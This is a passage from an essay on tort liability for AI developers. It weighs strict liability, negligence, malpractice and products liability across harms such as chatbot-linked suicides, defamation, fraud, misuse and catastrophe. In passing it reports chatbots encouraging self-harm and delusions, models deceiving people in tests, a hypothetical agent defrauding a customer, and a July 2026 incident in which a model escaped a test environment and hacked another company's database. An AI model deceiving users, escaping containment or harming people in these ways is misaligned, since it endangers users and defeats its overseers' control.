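*AI Malpractice* therefore favours strict liability for AI developers in the near term, although Sharkey and Ramakrishnan both cite Choi as a supporter of a malpractice standard. Choi compares AI with early aviation, which the law treated as an exceptionally dangerous activity before flying became common. In the longer term, he would apply malpractice to work on which experts disagree and ordinary negligence to work on which they share baseline standards.

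Choi (2024) wrote in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, an essay for Lawfare that September, that "fault should be the default". He argued that strict liability makes developers use what they know about preventing harm only if they know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, and that otherwise it is merely a penalty. He still called strict liability the right choice for critics who think AI isn't ready for public release. *AI Malpractice* had recommended it more generally, as the best rule for the time being.

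The choice between ordinary negligence and malpractice could decide a case. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, gives the example of OpenAI, which in March 2023 published an account of the risks it had identified and its attempts to reduce them. Under ordinary negligence, jurors could find that those attempts were inadequate or that OpenAI should not have released the technology so widely. Under malpractice, OpenAI could answer that it had done more than most similar companies, and it might win.

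Crootof agrees with Choi about strict liability for now, but she finds his word "essential" vague and his discussion of it too brief. The vagueness matters more now because Choi's description of AI as a newcomer has quickly become outdated. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that AI is "reaching more people than ever", and adds that foundation models already do the work of programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives.

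AI is now common, but whether it is essential depends on the use. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans would suffer more from losing it than most users of a companion app. Under Choi's framework, courts that find AI essential would move away from strict liability and be more inclined to defer to developers on contested questions. Developers could gain this protection because people depend on them, even if their models were no safer.

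### Sharma's licensed engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would go further and make AI engineering a profession by law. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards, and tribunals could discipline those who didn't.

Her example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in the tools' training and testing and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

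Sharma thinks a new standard of care would do little to change such practices without institutions to enforce it. Choi worries that the field is too young and divided, but Sharma answers that forming a profession would force it to mature. Choi does not think malpractice liability requires licences, though he agrees that they could keep out unqualified people. He also notes the concern that licences would shrink the workforce while countries compete over AI.

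Licensing might give an engineer grounds to refuse an order to release an unsafe model. But it relies on individual employees to resist their employers. A tribunal would also have little to enforce until the profession has agreed on standards.

### Product or process

Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence, partly because products liability doesn't cover some harms, such as those from a model that a company uses only internally. He also thinks products liability can direct jurors' attention to the wrong thing even where it applies, and he shows this by comparing two standard California jury instructions.

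In a design defect case under the risk-utility test, the injured person must prove that the defendant made or supplied the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer alternative design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been.

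In a negligence case, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The negligence instruction covers everything the defendant did, but the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless. California's design instruction gives the injured person an advantage because the company must justify its design.

The idea of an alternative design suits some claims about AI. Suppose a company's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model, tells the model to please users above all. If the model then endorses a user's delusions, the user's lawyers can describe a safer prompt. But most of a model's behaviour comes from training, in which an automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Ramakrishnan says developers discover these numbers rather than design them.

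Suppose nothing was wrong with the system prompt, but training had left the model with a hidden tendency to encourage self-harm, which another month of testing would have revealed. The developer didn't reject a safer set of model weights, and the victim's lawyers can't specify one for the jury. Their complaint is that the company tested too little before release. Jurors could consider that complaint by treating a better-tested model as the alternative design, but under a negligence instruction they would consider it directly.

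Design-defect law fits worse when the mistake occurs after release. A company's software might flag suspicious use of a model for employees to review. If an employee ignores an obvious warning and a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the model's design may not be defective. How much human review is enough also depends on how good the software is, so it makes sense to judge the two together. Jurors can do that in a negligence case, but in a design case they would have to separate the software from the staff.

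Choi had similarly complained in *AI Malpractice* that products liability treats an AI system as a separate object and plays down the people who built it. Sharkey answered that products liability doesn't exclude what those people did. Manufacturing defects often result from human error, and an injured person can cite a developer's choices about hyperparameters, the cleaning of training data or testing as evidence that the product was defective.

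Ramakrishnan grants that this is "true enough" but replies that products liability can distort the importance of those choices. In the cyberattack example, the jury might hear about the employee's mistake and still have to decide whether the model was defective. Suing for negligence as well may not solve the problem, because jurors hear both claims together and courts often insist on consistent findings. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that a jury could not find both that a car's design was free of defects and that the company had designed it negligently.

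Ramakrishnan is right that some careless conduct leaves no defect in the product. His broader claim is a prediction about how jurors will think, which he supports with jury instructions and court rulings rather than experiments. For many claims about training and testing, jurors would hear the same evidence under either rule, and California's burden of proof might affect the result more than the word "design".

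### What a malfunction should prove

Negligence has its own weakness, because the injured person must prove what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan expects victims' lawyers to find evidence of carelessness in cases as bad as a chatbot urging a child to kill himself, or agreeing with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to murder him. But the expense and uncertainty of the search may lead a family to accept a low settlement or not to sue at all.

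Expert witnesses may also be hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies, and some may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models depend on the same companies for access.

Ramakrishnan's solution is to let a malfunction count as evidence of negligence. If the family proves the chatbot behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts already allow this under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which covers accidents that ordinarily happen only when somebody has been careless. Many states have a similar rule in products liability, under which an obvious malfunction can be evidence of a defect. The developer could still offer evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and the jury could believe it. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless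 it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan says a malfunction could be defined either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. He is also open to strict products liability for a narrow class of extreme behaviour, which brings him closer to Sharkey than his general defence of negligence suggests.

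The definition of a malfunction matters because a malfunction can have much harsher consequences in products liability. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) objects to the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate when particular physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned.

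An AI developer typically expresses a safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". It intends the safe outcome itself, so every failure departs from its intention and counts as a malfunction. The developer would be strictly liable even if it had built the system carefully and the failure was unavoidable. Manufacturing defect doctrine, which seemed to apply little to software, would then cover nearly every failed safety measure. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax".

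Suppose one company's filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 replies that encourage self-harm, and a rival has no filter. When the thousandth reply gets through and a user is hurt, the company with the filter is strictly liable, because it intended to block that reply. The rival never intended to block such replies, so its victims would have to show that the chatbot's design was defective. They might well succeed, but the more careful company would have the weaker defence.

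Ramakrishnan's definitions avoid most of this problem because they depend on what the chatbot did, whatever its developer intended. If both chatbots urged a user to kill himself, both malfunctioned. The company with the filter could then use the filter and its test results as evidence of reasonable care, but reasonable care would be no defence under strict liability.

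## Which liability rule fits which harm

Judges have struggled to classify software partly because it is intangible. Sharkey would have them ignore tangibility and consider how much damage the technology could do.

### Sharkey's definition of a product

Under Sharkey's test, a court would allow a products liability claim over anything that exposes society to "risks of grave, widespread harm". She relies on a passage in the Third Restatement under which judges should consider the policies behind strict liability when the definition of a product doesn't settle whether something is one. She puts most weight on mass production, because a flaw in a mass-produced thing can hurt many people.

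Some courts have reasoned this way about ordinary goods. An Ohio court held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool, though tangible, was not a product because the builder had no mass market over which to spread the cost of an injury. A federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because the publisher hadn't tailored them to individual buyers.

The test would probably allow products liability claims over ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since each developer supplies the same underlying software to everyone. It might exclude claims over an AI agent that a developer had trained further on one law firm's documents to imitate the firm's style. That resembles custom work, which courts treat as a service and judge by whether the provider took reasonable care. The company that supplied the underlying model could still be liable for a defective component.

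Publishers mass-produce books too, which is one difficulty for Sharkey's test. She points out that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and she doubts that liability should depend on the form information takes. But if form doesn't matter, her test seems to allow claims over the mushroom guide in *Winter* as well, and the court rejected those partly out of concern for free speech.

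The test also requires a judge to decide how dangerous a technology is before anyone has presented evidence, so a well-drafted complaint might be enough to satisfy it.

Sharkey suggests that courts could avoid classification by looking for the cheapest cost avoider. The Florida court in *Brookes v. Lyft* came close to this by reasoning that Lyft was best placed to control the risk from its app. This approach identifies who should be responsible, but it doesn't settle whether that company should pay even if it took reasonable care, which is the main difference between the rival rules.

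### From one framework to several rules

In 2024 Sharkey called products liability "the most promising approach" to regulating AI. In the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability* (2026; forthcoming in the *California Law Review*, 2027), Abraham and Sharkey now argue that no single liability rule is enough.

They reject three uniform solutions as usually unworkable: treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service subject to negligence, and giving it all immunity, as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act does for websites that carry other people's posts. They would instead choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation, depending on how people use the AI and what kind of harm it causes. They would also apply intentional torts such as defamation and invasion of privacy. According to Ramakrishnan, the manuscript leaves some harms with no liability.

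Abraham and Sharkey also play down the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out why an AI system did what it did. They argue that jurors can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without reconstructing the system's reasoning. This is a change for Abraham. He and the legal scholar Robert Rabin had argued that self-driving cars would overwhelm traditional tort law with disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures".

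Sharkey has given up the idea that products liability could serve as the framework for AI as a whole, and with it much of her disagreement with Ramakrishnan. The change is smaller than it looks. She had already noted in her 2024 essay that damage to reputation isn't a classic products liability harm, and in her Lawfare article she left custom software to negligence. The design defect standard also remains one of the tools that she and Abraham would use for self-driving cars and chatbots.

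Applying different rules to different harms creates a problem, because one event can cause several harms. If a chatbot falsely tells a man that his neighbour is a child abuser and he attacks the neighbour, the neighbour has suffered injury, defamation and distress. Abraham and Sharkey recognise that the common law spent centuries moving towards more uniform standards, and they leave open whether courts can manage several different ones.

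The abstract doesn't assign a rule to each harm. The table gives the matches that the scholars' arguments best support.

| Harm | Rule that reaches it best | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries from cars and medical devices | Products liability | Expert evidence; preemption for some devices |
| Self-harm or violence after chatbot conversations | Products liability or negligence | Proof of cause |
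| Defamation and invasion of privacy | Intentional torts | Rules about state of mind |
| Financial or emotional loss alone | Negligence, with a new duty | Courts' reluctance to create one |
| Misuse by third parties | Negligence | Tracing the model; limits on duty |
| Catastrophe | Disputed | No company could pay |

### Cars and medical devices

A car is a product by any definition, so someone hurt by a self-driving one can claim that its design was defective. Sharkey favours this route, while Abbott would switch to negligence once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Neither route requires jurors to understand the software, just as courts have never needed to explain how a human driver's brain works. Ramakrishnan notes that jurors in ordinary car cases consider a model's fatality rate, the manufacturer's policies and its decision to sell the car.

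Pedestrians may find it harder than passengers to recover damages under the consumer expectations test. California extended strict products liability to bystanders in 1969, but the test is still based on what buyers expect, and a pedestrian hasn't bought the car. A buyer might prefer a car that brakes gently over one that throws its passengers forward to avoid hitting someone in the road. The risk-utility test suits such cases better because jurors can count the pedestrian's injuries along with everyone else's.

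Products liability also applies to AI medical devices unless full FDA approval preempts the claim. Sharkey expects the FDA to oversee any chatbot that a company sells to clinicians for diagnosis. A patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain is in a position closer to that of the families suing over chatbot conversations.

Ramakrishnan identifies a problem with measuring medical AI against human professionals. If nearly all doctors use the same program to diagnose an illness, their error rate will be the program's error rate. The program could then never fall below the standard, however many diagnoses it got wrong. Abbott's test has the same problem, at least in fields where people stop working without AI.

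### Self-harm and violence after chatbot conversations

Families bring these claims under both products liability and negligence, and the court in *Garcia* allowed both to proceed. Sharkey's test would allow the products liability claim, while Ramakrishnan would rely on negligence and treat encouraging suicide as a malfunction.

He is more cautious when a chatbot only supplies information. A person at risk of suicide might ask about tall buildings nearby, which is a harmless question from most people. He would consider holding the developer liable if it had failed to use readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress, but he thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for these claims.

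Some scholars propose vicarious liability, under which a company would be liable for its AI's conduct as an employer is for an employee's. Ramakrishnan objects that this makes liability depend on irrelevant details. In his example, a user tells one of a company's chatbots that she is suicidal, and a week later a different chatbot from the same company gives her information about buildings. The second chatbot had no record of the first conversation, so it wasn't "negligent". It makes more sense to ask whether the company should have connected the two conversations.

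Causation is likely to be the hardest part of many of these cases. In a negligence case, the family must show that the developer tested too little, that the chatbot contributed to the death, and that better testing would have prevented it. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* alleges a pre-existing mental illness, which makes it harder to say what would have happened otherwise.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks strict liability is needed because the opacity of AI models makes this link so hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant's carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Calabresi, sitting as a judge, reasoned that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a court could infer that the negligence caused it. Strict liability would spare the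 family from proving what better testing would have done, but not from proving that the chatbot contributed to the death. Ramakrishnan suggests, though he calls this speculative, that judges who hear no evidence of carelessness might demand stronger proof of that contribution.

### Defamation and invasion of privacy

A chatbot that falsely tells people a man is a convicted arsonist damages his reputation without physically injuring him. Abraham and Sharkey would apply the existing torts of defamation and invasion of privacy to such cases. This is sensible, since judges have long balanced those torts against free speech, and products liability has no comparable rules.

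Their approach works best where liability depends on what the AI produced, but parts of these torts depend on what the defendant knew. A public figure suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when no employee saw the statement. Disclosure of private facts raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that receives intimate information in confidence and then publishes it. By his account, that tort currently requires recklessness, so a developer that was only careless would escape liability. He sees a strong case for a new duty but admits it could be a heavy burden on developers.

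Companies may fear defamation claims less than product claims. When Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, was asked about losing Section 230's protection during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), she answered that the worry was products liability, not defamation. Sharkey considers this the most telling moment of the hearing.

### Financial and emotional loss

An AI agent told to keep an online shop profitable might cheat a customer out of her savings. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer probably wouldn't have to compensate her, even if it had skipped tests that would have revealed this tendency. This is because the general duty of care covers bodily injury and property damage, and extends to purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

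In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. The developer of the cheating agent is in the accountants' position. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole".

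The same gap exists for emotional harm. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations and leaves her severely distressed but physically unhurt, she may have no negligence claim. Courts make exceptions for people who see a close relative killed or who narrowly escape injury themselves, but rarely for customers. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court rejected a negligence claim by vegetarians who were distressed after a restaurant served them meat.

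Both AI systems fall short of what consumers expect, which could support a products liability claim. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts have rarely allowed such claims for emotional harm either, and the cheated customer may never have used the developer's product.

He proposes a new duty within negligence. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person did them. He keeps the duty narrow because a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress might make OpenAI liable for withdrawing GPT-4o, a model whose loss some users compared to a death.

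Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster. The bank allegedly had reason to know from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to an agent it made, and that researchers have already caught leading models deceiving people in tests. But the bank's warning signs were about one man, and a court might hesitate to treat test results about a model as a warning about every conversation it will have with millions of customers.

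### Misuse, theft and internal use

Products liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution, and Ramakrishnan describes harms that this requirement excludes. If an employee steals a dangerous model from a developer's poorly guarded servers and uses it to kill people, the developer hasn't commercially distributed the model. The same is true if spies intercept a model on its way to a government laboratory, or if a developer lends one to an outside tester without noticing that a criminal works there.

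Negligence can apply to all three. In a 2008 anthrax case, the Florida Supreme Court recognised that anyone who holds such a substance must take care to stop others from stealing it and using it to kill.

Internal use is probably the most important omission. A company might use an unreleased model to find customers on message boards, where it could encourage a stranger's delusions. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's database. Such a model can pose the grave, widespread danger that Sharkey's definition emphasises, but products liability wouldn't apply because nobody had sold it.

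Open releases are harder to classify. If a company gives a model away to promote its other business, a court might call that commercial distribution. If the developer has no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly doesn't apply. Courts could extend it to such releases, but because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable, a hobbyist who put the model in a free app might become liable too.

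The limit hardly affects the current chatbot suits, because the companies had put those chatbots on the market. It matters more as companies use unreleased models for more work.

When a criminal misuses a model that is on the market, Sharkey would ask whether the developer was the cheapest cost avoider. Ramakrishnan worries that a design claim may fail because courts focus on buyers. He cites a 1998 case over a bomb made from fertiliser. A federal appeals court dismissed the victims' claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, even though a farmer's expectations had little to do with what the victims needed.

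Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability here because a dangerous ability can also be useful. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, but its developer earns little from the attacks that defenders use it to prevent. If the developer must pay for every attack the model enables, however careful it was, it may withhold a model that would have prevented more attacks than it enabled. Jurors in a negligence case can weigh those benefits. The weakness of this approach is that judges may go further and rule that the developer owed the victims no duty at all, and Ramakrishnan accepts that they sometimes should.

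### Catastrophe

American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Someone who loses a hand to a neighbour's tiger can recover damages even if the neighbour took precautions. Weil would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI, so that developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

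According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence can't do this because it deals with precautions. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's behaviour, there may be no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model may itself be careless. As the British judge Lord Reid said in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about cricket, if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, and a jury would be unlikely to accept that argument.

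The comparison with tigers also has a legal weakness, because an activity must be uncommon to count as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread quickly among models. Weil's side could reply that only a handful of companies develop frontier models, however many people use them.

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns bankruptcy. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second, but the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $800 billion, strict liability costs it an expected $8 billion either way, so it chooses the more profitable release.

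Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then owe nothing. The safer release saves the developer $8 billion in expected liability if it is sure of that finding, and $2 billion if it sees a one in four chance. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could use the prospect of avoiding liability to argue for more testing, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

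The reasoning is sound, but the same bankruptcy limits the incentive. The safer release spares the public $40 billion in expected damage, but the developer would give up at most $8 billion in profit to choose it.

A second example of Ramakrishnan's shows how much this matters. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on safety and face a 1% risk of causing that harm, $50 million for a 0.5% risk, or $200 million for a 0.1% risk. He thinks negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose either of the safer options. With the cheapest option, it expects to lose 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so its total expected cost is $60 million. It would pay $50 million for safety instead if that were certain to satisfy a jury. It wouldn't pay $200 million if it cared only about money, even though this would reduce the expected harm to the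 public by $1.8 billion compared with the cheapest option.

Negligence also works only if jurors can tell the safer choice from the riskier one. Written standards would help them. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain that courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of an industry's safety standards, as strong evidence of negligence. California and New York now require large AI developers to adopt protocols against catastrophic risks.

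Strict liability compensates victims better. If the $800 billion developer causes $1 trillion of damage, victims could recover up to 80 cents on the dollar whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, they would get nothing from a careful developer. After a $5 trillion disaster, though, even strict liability would yield at most 16 cents on the dollar.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay earlier by letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Punitive damages would account for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 risk of a much smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If the court adds $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident,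 the developer faces an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

This would give a developer a reason to care about disasters too large for any court to deal with afterwards. But it only works if a smaller accident comes first and a court can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A $100 billion award would also bankrupt many developers, and a developer that expects to go bankrupt after the smaller accident has little reason to worry about the size of the larger one.
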